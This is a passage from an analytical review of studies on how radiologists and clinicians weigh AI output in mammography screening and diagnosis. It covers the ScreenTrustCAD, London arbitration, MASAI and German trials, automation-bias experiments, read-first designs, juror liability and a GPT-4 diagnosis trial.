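*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022. Two radiologists and Lunit's AI program, Insight MMG, each judged every mammogram without access to the others' results. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists, not necessarily the original readers, held a consensus discussion and decided whether to recall the woman. They could see the AI score and outlines during the discussion. Lunit paid part of the trial's costs.

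Because all three readers judged every case, the researchers could calculate how many cancers each combination would have found among the 55,581 women. At least one of the two radiologists flagged 250 cancers. One radiologist plus AI would have found 261, and all three readers together found 269. One radiologist plus AI flagged 21% more women than the two radiologists did, but the consensus discussion dismissed so many of these flags that recalls fell by 4%. The hospital later replaced one of its two human readers with the software, according to Imaging Technology News (2024).

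A second analysis followed the flags through the consensus discussion. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, published in 2025, covered 54,991 of the women:

| Who flagged the case | Cases | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
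| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

When only one reader had flagged a case, the consensus readers were three times as likely to recall the woman if that reader was a radiologist rather than the AI. But the women they recalled on an AI flag alone were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled on a single radiologist's flag. Including flags dismissed at consensus, AI-only flags led to about ten cancer detections per 1,000 flags, compared with about five for flags from a single radiologist. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a similar gap for invasive cancer alone, which was found in 13% of women recalled on an AI flag and 3.07% of those recalled on a single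 radiologist's flag.

The consensus readers also gave little weight to AI when it had found nothing. They recalled 623 women whom only radiologists had flagged, and 18 of them (2.9%) had cancer. Of the 730 women they recalled after an AI flag, with or without a radiologist's, 217 (29.7%) had cancer. If they had dismissed every case that AI had not flagged, they would have spared 605 women a false alarm and missed 18 of the 235 cancers. Few programmes would adopt that rule outright, but the AI result probably deserved more weight, both when it flagged a case and when it did not.

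### Distrust of AI, or signs that radiologists can't see

One explanation is that the consensus readers trusted their colleagues more than they trusted the software. Dembrower and colleagues favour this explanation, but AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* also quotes their suggestion that the AI-flagged mammograms may contain signs that are "less obvious for a radiologist". In that case, the consensus readers looked at the outlined area and saw nothing that justified a recall.

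The difference in cancer yield doesn't show whether the consensus readers judged AI flags and radiologists' flags by different standards. Suppose they recall any woman whose chance of cancer they put above 2%, whether AI or a radiologist flagged her. If most AI-only flags look harmless and a few look alarming, they will recall only those few women, many of whom will have cancer. If most of the radiologists' flags look mildly suspicious, they will recall more women and find fewer cancers per recall. A single standard could therefore produce the first two rows of the table. Follow-up of the flagged women who were not recalled would be more informative, and the researchers plan to count the interval cancers among them.

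A third possibility is that the consensus readers were deferring to colleagues, much as the Dutch second readers seem to have deferred to a visible "normal". When AI alone flagged a case, the consensus readers knew that two radiologists had already passed it. In the first report on the trial, Dembrower and colleagues suggested that this knowledge nudged them towards dismissal. A case that only one radiologist flagged had also been passed twice, but once by AI. If the consensus readers were deferring, the trial probably understates what AI would contribute as a replacement for one radiologist, because in that arrangement they would know of only one colleague's "normal".

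The consensus readers recalled 57.2% of women when both radiologists had flagged the case and 38.6% when AI and one radiologist had. Signs that radiologists can't see are a weaker explanation for this difference, because a radiologist had noticed something in every case in the second group. Visibility could still explain it, since a sign that two radiologists notice is probably easier to see than a sign that only one notices.

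AI alone flagged 19 of the cancers that the consensus readers recalled, and its outline matched the tumour site in all 19. Two radiologists had passed each of these mammograms, but two radiologists who could see the outline then agreed to a recall. Some signs that radiologists overlook are evidently visible once pointed out.

A cleaner test would show consensus readers the same mammogram and outline, labelled at random as coming from a colleague or from AI. Unlike the lay people in the advice experiment described earlier, radiologists may respond differently to the two labels, since many have used older detection software that produced far more false marks.

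### Arbitrating AI flags in London

The Stockholm results don't show how many dismissed flags were correct. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) could count such flags in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* because they used old mammograms from women whose later health they knew. They started with 50,000 women from two London screening centres, with 39 months of follow-up, and excluded about 9%, mostly because the AI system couldn't process their images. For the remaining 45,602, they paired the first reader's original decision with either the original second reader's decision or the result from a Google AI system.

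Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases, of which 3,449 came from the human pairing and 5,283 from the pairing with AI. Earlier studies had mostly simulated arbitration. In this study, people arbitrated both sets of cases under the same conditions, although they knew that no woman's care depended on the result.

The amount of extra arbitration depended heavily on each centre's rules. One centre arbitrates only disagreements, and its caseload rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. The other arbitrates every proposed recall, even when both readers agree, and its caseload rose by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125. But AI halved the number of first-stage human readings. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, the published counts imply that total reading time falls by about a third at each centre. Warren and colleagues give somewhat larger savings of 36%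 and 44%.

Final accuracy was about the same whether the second reader was AI or human. After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% with two human readers. Sensitivity looks low because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared only at the next screening, three years later. The arbitrators overruled 2,307 of the 3,124 AI flags on women without cancer (74%). They also overruled 93 AI flags on women who did have cancer. Of those cancers, 13 had been caught at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening.

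Arbitration cut the AI system's potential lead in earlier detection from 73 cancers to ten. Of the 371 cancers that the original screening had missed, the first reader or AI flagged 124, while the two human readers had flagged 51 between them. After arbitration, 31 remained flagged in the AI pairing and 21 in the human one.

Evaluations that stop before arbitration can be misleading. The companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimated that replacing one reader with AI would raise cancer detection before arbitration by 17.7% or 20.2%, depending on the centre's arbitration rule. In the arbitrated cases, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

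Whether the arbitrators made a mistake is less clear. Warren and colleagues knew the exact location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women whose correct flags the arbitrators overruled. The AI system had outlined only the cancer in 24 of these women, the cancer and other areas in 20, and one of several cancers in four. In the remaining 36 it had marked the wrong place, where further tests might not have found the cancer. Some of those 36 flags were probably correct only by chance. The system flagged 7% of women without cancer, and at that rate it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with missed cancers even if it had detected none of the cancers.

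In all, the arbitrators dismissed about 2,400 AI flags, and 3.9% of the women concerned turned out to have cancer. Recalling all of them would have more than doubled the number of recalls. Most dismissals were therefore defensible individually on the information the arbitrators had, but together they removed most of the benefit of adding the AI reader. In Stockholm, the cancer rate was similar, at 3.4%, among women whom the consensus readers recalled on a single radiologist's flag. The comparison is rough because London's 3.9% includes cancers that nobody could have confirmed at the time. It still suggests that some programmes recall women on a radiologist's flag at about the same likelihood of cancer at which others dismiss an AI flag.

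The arbitrators had specific reasons for doubt. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms on file, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI pairing. The AI system didn't use those earlier images. If a suspicious spot had looked the same three years before, an arbitrator had good grounds to think it harmless, though in these cases the spot was cancerous or the cancer was somewhere else. The 93 cases also averaged 1.27 false outlines each, more than twice the figure for all women with cancer.

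General distrust of the AI may also have played a part. The AI outlines appeared on the images and the human readers' opinions on paper, so the arbitrators always knew which opinions came from the AI. Of the 21 who completed a survey afterwards, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the system, the second-lowest of five options, and 12 complained that it flagged too many calcifications. Warren and colleagues suggest adding confidence scores to the outlines and telling arbitrators how past cases turned out. Scores alone may not be enough, since the Stockholm consensus readers saw such scores and still recalled fewer than one in 20 of the women whom only AI had flagged.

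### AI as a third reader

Adding AI as a third reader keeps both radiologists but increases the work at the consensus stage. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on 15,356 women in the German screening programme. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. The AI program Transpara scored the same images from 1 to 10, and every case that scored 10 went to a consensus conference, where the two readers and a programme director could see the AI result.

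The programme found 115 cancers, ten of which only AI had flagged. Cases sent to the conference rose by 61%, from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls rose from 689 to 838. So the conference recalled 149 of the 861 women whom only AI had flagged, or 17%, and 6.7% of those recalled had cancer. The corresponding figures in Stockholm were 4.6% and 22%. The German readers seem to have been much more willing than those in Stockholm to act on an AI flag, and to have raised more false alarms as a result, though the two programmes also used different software and thresholds.

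The German results give some support to the idea that AI detects signs that people find hard to see. Four of the nine invasive cancers that only AI flagged were purely lobular, a type that often distorts the surrounding tissue without forming a distinct lump. AI flagged 13 of the 14 lobular cancers in the study, while the average radiologist flagged seven. But all nine belonged to a relatively slow-growing subtype, so finding them early may matter less than it would for faster-growing cancers. AI also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists caught, including four of the aggressive triple-negative type. Lehnen and colleagues estimate that replacing one radiologist with AI would have caught the ten cancers but missed four or five others.

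In a Hungarian programme, a single further radiologist, rather than a consensus conference, reviewed the cases that AI had flagged and both human readers had passed. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* reports 24 additional cancers from 70 additional recalls, a much better ratio than ten from 149. All these counts leave out cancers that every reader missed, so they can't be used to measure how strongly human and AI errors correlate.

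### When the radiologist can see the AI result

In the Swedish MASAI trial, by contrast, radiologists could see the AI's risk score as they read the images. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. For women in the AI group, the AI program Transpara gave a score from 1 to 10, which appeared in the radiologist's worklist and beside the images. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, about 92% of the total, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the images without the marks. The program labelled the riskiest 1% separately, and radiologists were to recall those women unless the flag was an obvious false alarm.

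Radiologists saw the AI's score from the start but saw its marks only after a first look. When a second radiologist read the case, they could also see the first one's opinion, as is normal in that region. The comparison group had two radiologists and no AI, and the second could also see the first's opinion, so neither group had blind second review.

The researchers expected the score to influence the radiologists and wanted to use that influence. A low score should make a reader less inclined to recall a healthy woman, and a high one should prompt a more careful search. However, a radiologist might skim the images when the score is low, and there would be no second reader to catch a missed cancer.

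The final results were good. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed almost 106,000 women for two years:

| | With visible AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women found that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The trial was designed to show that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20%, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% fall in interval cancers among its headline figures, but this could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

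The higher sensitivity in the AI group comes mainly from 76 extra cancers found at screening and only slightly from 11 fewer interval cancers. ecancer reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, with 82 and 93 interval cancers respectively. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Even so, the results rule out the worst fear about this design, that radiologists reading alone with a reassuring AI score in view would miss many more cancers.

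### Why MASAI can't isolate the effect of visibility

MASAI compared two complete ways of running a screening programme. The AI group differed from the other group in the number of readers per mammogram, the sorting of cases by risk, the visible scores, the marks and the instruction about the riskiest 1%. Any of these differences could have improved detection. Sorting alone might help if radiologists concentrate better on a short list in which one woman in 14 has cancer than on a long list in which almost nobody does.

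To measure the effect of showing radiologists the AI output, a trial would need a third group with the same software and sorting rule, in which radiologists recorded a decision before seeing that output. The programme could then send disagreements to arbitration. MASAI had no such group, so we don't know whether a blind version would have done better or worse.

Lång and colleagues concluded that the visible scores and marks had not caused harmful automation bias, since the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups in the first 80,000 women. This is weak evidence because one reader normally raises fewer false alarms than two, as Lång and colleagues note, so the rate should have fallen in the AI group if nothing else had changed. The AI output may have led radiologists to recall more healthy women, offsetting the reduction from single reading. The false-alarm rate also doesn't show whether radiologists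 missed cancers because the AI score was low. Experiments that deliberately show readers wrong AI output can measure such effects directly, though under more artificial conditions.

Showing radiologists the AI's assessment can lower their sensitivity. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. With AI support, their sensitivity fell from 84% to 78% and their specificity rose from 67% to 85%. They flagged 59% of the examinations without AI and 46% with it, while the AI alone flagged 36%. Their rate had moved towards the AI's, so they raised fewer false alarms and missed more cancers. The proportion of women with cancer was far higher than in ordinary screening, but the result shows that the direction of the effect depends on how often readers flag examinations without AI.

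*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a large German programme in which the AI warning could not influence the radiologist's first judgement. The software displayed a warning only after the radiologist had judged a high-risk mammogram to be unsuspicious, and the radiologist could then reconsider. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. But women were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and the researchers had to adjust statistically for differences in readers and cases. The study also had no comparison group in which radiologists saw the same warnings earlier, so it can't show how much the delay contributed.

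Britain is now running a larger trial, called EDITH. The UK government's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* announced a study of nearly 700,000 women, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that five AI systems would be tested at 30 sites from April 2025. The trial started later than planned. Its entry in the public registry ISRCTN, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), dates from late November 2025 and lists the trial as recruiting, with a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres.

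## Doctors shown an AI finding before or after reading the image themselves

Screening trials can show whether a programme that uses AI finds more cancers, but researchers can't control which images the AI gets wrong. In a reader experiment, researchers know the right answer for every image and choose what each reader sees and when, so they can include enough AI errors to measure how readers respond to them. The AI in these experiments is therefore wrong far more often than a product in daily use should be, and the results apply to the cases where it errs, not to a reader's whole workload.

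### Cancers that the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms twice while a camera tracked their eyes. The readers worked without AI the first time and with Lunit's software six weeks later. The software outlined any area to which it gave a suspicion score of 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the software would often be wrong. It marked 26 cancers correctly, missed 14, put false marks on 14 normal mammograms and left the other six normal ones unmarked.

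On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The simple copying model would produce this drop if readers accepted the AI's negative result 45% of the time and otherwise read as usual. By contrast, English second readers seem to have found cancers that the first reader missed about as often whether or not they could see the first reader's opinion.

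The eye tracking gives some idea of how this happened. When readers looked at cancers that the AI had missed, their rate of fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' interpretation that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and so missed lesions. Familiarity with the images is an unlikely cause, because the readers were seeing all 60 for the second time and their fixations did not change when the AI was correct.

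But the change in gaze was small, less than one fixation over a 25-second reading, while sensitivity fell by almost half. A reader can miss a tumour by never looking at it, or by looking at it and deciding that it is harmless because the software left it unmarked. Average gaze over the whole image fits either explanation, because losing a single fixation matters a great deal if it would have landed on the tumour. Requiring readers to search the whole image would help with the first kind of miss but not the second.

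On the 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, whereas automation bias would be expected to lower it. Readers also paused more briefly on these images, for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, in which the software drew three outlines with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read without AI, but only two did after seeing the outlines.

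The low scores may explain this. A reader who is already worried about a spot may find it reassuring that the software rates it at only 35 out of 100. Readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone once they had AI, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity together. The study of 758 examinations described earlier found that combination too, but six normal mammograms without marks are too few to test this idea. The 21% figure means that most readers working alone also wanted to recall the women whom the AI had wrongly flagged.

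The practical effect of the missed cancers depends on how often the software misses one. If it misses 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points, overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points. To compensate, the AI would have to raise sensitivity by about 3.6 points on the other 90%. If it misses 20%, it would have to raise sensitivity by eight points on the other 80%. Readers might also trust a reliable product more than they trusted this one, which was wrong on nearly half of the cases. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to good AI performance might not notice when a software update makes it worse. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

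Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers set their software to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. But extra marks take time. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

Results were more favourable to AI in another eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, which compared 12 breast screening radiologists from ten institutions with and without AI. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported that they detected cancer more accurately with AI and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas. The two results are compatible because Taib and colleagues deliberately used many cases in which the software was wrong.

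Wrong advice did even more harm in an earlier experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps include both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, because neither figure is compared with reading alone.

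### Radiologists who read first and then changed a correct answer

A natural remedy is to have the radiologist commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) tested both orders in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*. Six breast radiologists each read 200 examinations, half of them from women with cancer, in three rounds at least a month apart, first without AI, then with it, and finally with AI and heatmaps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers altered 30% of the AI's recommendations without telling the radiologists, moving each by one category on a scale like BI-RADS so that it was wrong but plausible.

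The radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it first. When they saw it after reading the images themselves, they abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

A difference of four readings is too small to show whether the order matters. Even if all 360 readings were independent, which they weren't because only six people made them, the data would be compatible with anything from a benefit of about 12 percentage points from reading the image first to a harm of about eight. The two rates also measure different things. Some of the 65 answers that matched the wrong advice would have been wrong in the same way without it, whereas all 61 in the other group began as correct answers. If anything, the similar percentages make reading first look more protective than it was.

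However, reading first left a record of the radiologist's correct initial answer in each of those 61 readings. A hospital that uses only the final answer loses all 61, but if it sends every changed answer to a third reader, that reader might restore them. The third reader would also have to review changes that corrected a mistake. This adds work, but the radiologist and the AI system disagreed in those cases, so they probably deserve another look. Pesapane's group recommends both an unaided first reading and a written note of the radiologist's impression before seeing the AI. Their results support the note more clearly than the unaided reading alone.

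Recording why the radiologist changed the answer would also help. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, asked trainee radiologists to read mammograms, reassess them with AI and explain any change. When they changed the rating, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as that they trusted it more than their own judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. An arbiter could reasonably treat these reasons differently, because the arbiter can check an overlooked finding on the image, whereas trust in the AI adds no information beyond the AI's own output.

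The heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's output, appeared to help a great deal. With them, radiologists followed wrong advice in 17.8% of readings when the advice came first and gave up a correct answer in 17.2% when it came second. Both rates were about half the earlier ones. On the examinations where the researchers left the advice unaltered, accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps.

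This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the heatmap round always came last, so the radiologists had already read the same 200 examinations twice and had more practice with the AI. Second, the researchers had altered the AI's original recommendation. If the heatmap still reflected the AI's original output, it may not have matched the altered recommendation, which could have warned an attentive reader. When a real AI system makes a mistake, its heatmap and recommendation come from the same faulty analysis, so the heatmap may make the mistake more convincing.

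Less experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 41.7% of AI-first readings, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. But each group had only two radiologists, and the difference is 25 readings against 18, so one unusually trusting person could account for it. Pesapane and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that wrong advice can mislead radiologists and that the effect can change, not as an estimate of how often this happens in screening.

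### Veterinary radiologists who rarely changed their answers

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of order earlier and more directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight had to answer first, and could then look at the AI's assessment and revise their answers. The researchers chose images that experts had found hard to agree on, and counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it. By that standard the AI was right on 94% of findings, which was better than the participants.

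| | AI visible from the start | AI visible after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a second opinion on a finding they reported and the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

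Answering first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The overall agreement rates look close because most findings were absent from most images, and everyone agreed they were absent.

A red triangle appeared beside any finding the AI rated at least 60% likely. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of findings rated just below 60% and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered before seeing the output reported 25% and 40%. This second group hardly ever revised an answer, so its 15-point increase must mostly reflect real differences between the findings. The first group's increase was 28 points, and the extra 13 points are a rough estimate of the triangle's effect.

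Seeing the AI finding from the start made little difference when the finding needed immediate care. Radiologists reported these AI-flagged findings 67% of the time if they saw the AI from the start and 65% if they answered first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the critical findings and so relied less on the AI.

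Which order is better depends on how often the AI is right. On clear-cut findings, doctors who saw the AI's finding at once were two percentage points more accurate than those who read the image first when the AI was right, and four points less accurate when it was wrong. If all errors are equally serious, showing the finding at once is better when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right much more often than that. But with so few participants, both differences could be due to chance, and overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, at 91% and 90%.

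The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, 65 of them to agree with the AI. They kept their own answer in about 95% of disagreements, though the AI was more accurate than they were. So answering first protected them from some of the AI's mistakes, but mainly because they took so little notice of it. An organisation that buys good software and then collects only the revised answers would benefit very little from it.

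This is hard to reconcile with the behavior of Pesapane's radiologists, who gave up a correct answer in a third of altered cases. Differences between the tasks might explain this. A veterinary radiologist who had just finished a list of 33 findings had to reopen it to change anything, and many of the findings were minor. The breast radiologists faced a single recommendation about cancer, one category away from their own. Previous experiments with lay people, which Fogliato and colleagues review, were also inconsistent. One found that people relied less on wrong advice if they answered first, another found a marginal gain in overall performance, and a third found no difference. The effect of committing first seems to depend on how much effort it takes to revise and how much is at stake.

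Both groups averaged about 190 seconds an image, although Fogliato and colleagues had expected answering first to take longer. Individual averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six, so a study of 19 people could easily have missed a moderate increase. The radiologists who answered first felt that the AI slowed them down. They rated it 2.5 out of 7 for speed, compared with 4.2 in the other group, and seemed less willing to use such a tool in their daily work.

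### How much weight the AI deserves

All of these experiments record how often doctors follow wrong advice, but even a doctor who gives an accurate AI the right weight will sometimes follow it when it is wrong. To judge whether doctors rely on the AI too much or too little, researchers also have to count how often doctors ignore its correct advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experiment described earlier, provides part of that count. Its 28 participants each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images with and without the AI, two weeks apart. One method of DNA sequencing needs samples with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), the AI was wrong and so was the participant, who had been right without it. In another 29, the AI was right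 and the participant corrected an estimate that had been wrong without it.

On that measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, but the estimates became more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. This is possible because a small shift across the 25% line can turn a right answer into a wrong one, while a large improvement that doesn't cross the line has no effect on whether the answer counts as right. Some of the 67 switches may also have had little to do with the AI. An expert who answers 27% one day might well answer 23% two weeks later without any advice, and the experiment had no second unaided round to measure how often this happens.

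Harmful switches were no more common with a ten-second countdown than without it, with 19 in each case. But the switches made with the countdown were worse, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it.

The participants seemed to have some sense of when to rely on the AI. They gave its estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own earlier one, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this difference is probably a statistical artefact. The AI is most likely to be closer to the truth when the expert's first estimate was unusually bad, and a second attempt after an unusually bad estimate tends to be better even without the AI.

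Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that radiologists make two mistakes when they weigh an AI prediction. In their experiment, professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI predictions did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own impression of the same image, which is the correlation neglect described earlier.

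The first mistake leads radiologists to waste good advice when they disagree with the AI, and the second makes them too confident when they agree with it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

Having radiologists judge the image before seeing the AI's prediction doesn't correct either mistake if they still weigh the two opinions themselves. The veterinary results suggest that it could make the first mistake worse. But it gives the hospital a blind answer for each case, which software could combine with the AI's prediction, using weights estimated from past cases with known answers. This form of score averaging would account for the overlap between the two sources without asking the radiologist to judge it. The hospital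 would have to accept that the final decision sometimes differs from what the radiologist would have chosen after seeing the AI's prediction.

### Jurors judging a missed brain bleed

Asking for a reading before the AI's result appears might also protect hospitals in court. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* presented mock jurors with a hypothetical case in which an AI system correctly flagged a CT scan of a patient's brain as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous for someone with a brain bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

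The researchers randomly assigned participants (nearly 300, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*) to one of two versions of the story. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. About 75% of participants given the single-reading version found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 53% of those given the double-reading version. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* announced the results when they appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026.

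The radiologist missed the same bleed and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions, which differed only in procedure. Jurors might reasonably take a second reading as a sign of care, since the legal test is whether a doctor took reasonable care, not just whether the diagnosis was right. But one could also judge a second reading more harshly, because the radiologist then had two chances to see the bleed and dismissed a correct warning at the second. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another, which could shift their view in either direction.

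What jurors know about the AI also affects their judgment. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same group, in which the radiologist's defence was weaker when an AI system had found what the radiologist missed. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient. That fell to a third when the researchers told them how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

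Bernstein, the lead author, told the managed-care journal AJMC (2026) that practices face a likely trade-off, since reading every scan twice takes longer but reduces legal liability when a radiologist misses something. Reading first may have another drawback. The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's finding rarely changed their minds and were less inclined to ask a colleague. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion in 9% of cases, compared with 22% among those who saw the AI from the start. If hospital radiologists behave the same way, a read-first rule that makes jurors more forgiving could also leave more disagreements with the AI unexamined, unless the hospital sends them to someone else.

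## Clinicians and language models diagnosing the same case

The image-reading software in these experiments didn't take the radiologist's opinion as an input, but a language model works from whatever text a clinician gives it. If that text includes the clinician's own diagnosis, the model's judgement may be the one that shifts.

### A language model as the first or second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors work through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, the doctors proposed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps. Graders marked each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from.

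In one group, 27 doctors pasted the case into a customised version of GPT-4 and could read its analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as PubMed or Google, and then pasted in the case together with their answers. In both groups, the model could then produce a synthesis of the two opinions, with their points of agreement and disagreement and a critique of each diagnosis. The doctors could question the model before submitting a final answer.

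Doctors scored 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. The AI alone averaged 87% (the abstract gives 90%), which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it. The 75% is the score of the second group's answers before they consulted the AI, not of a separate control group, so part of their rise to 82% may come from looking at the case again.

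An earlier trial with the same cases found almost no benefit from giving doctors a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Everett and colleagues credit their customised system for the improvement in their own trial. Their participants had also used generative AI more, which may have helped.

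The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to detect a ten-point difference, so it could easily have missed a three-point one. The results are compatible with a range from a 7.6-point advantage for AI first to a 1.7-point advantage for AI second. Even the ten-point target was optimistic, because the calculation behind it treated cases as independent, although each doctor contributed three or four.

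Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16 points). These decisions make up only four of the 19 marks but matter most to a patient. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result needs confirmation.

It also doesn't show that AI first is safer. The model scored higher than unaided doctors on these cases, so anything that drew doctors towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites another randomised trial in which wrong recommendations from a language model lowered doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the doctors had received 20 hours of AI literacy training.

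Unlike the veterinary radiologists, the doctors who answered first were willing to change their minds. All 14 doctors who never asked the AI a follow-up question still revised something after reading its analysis. Across the group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

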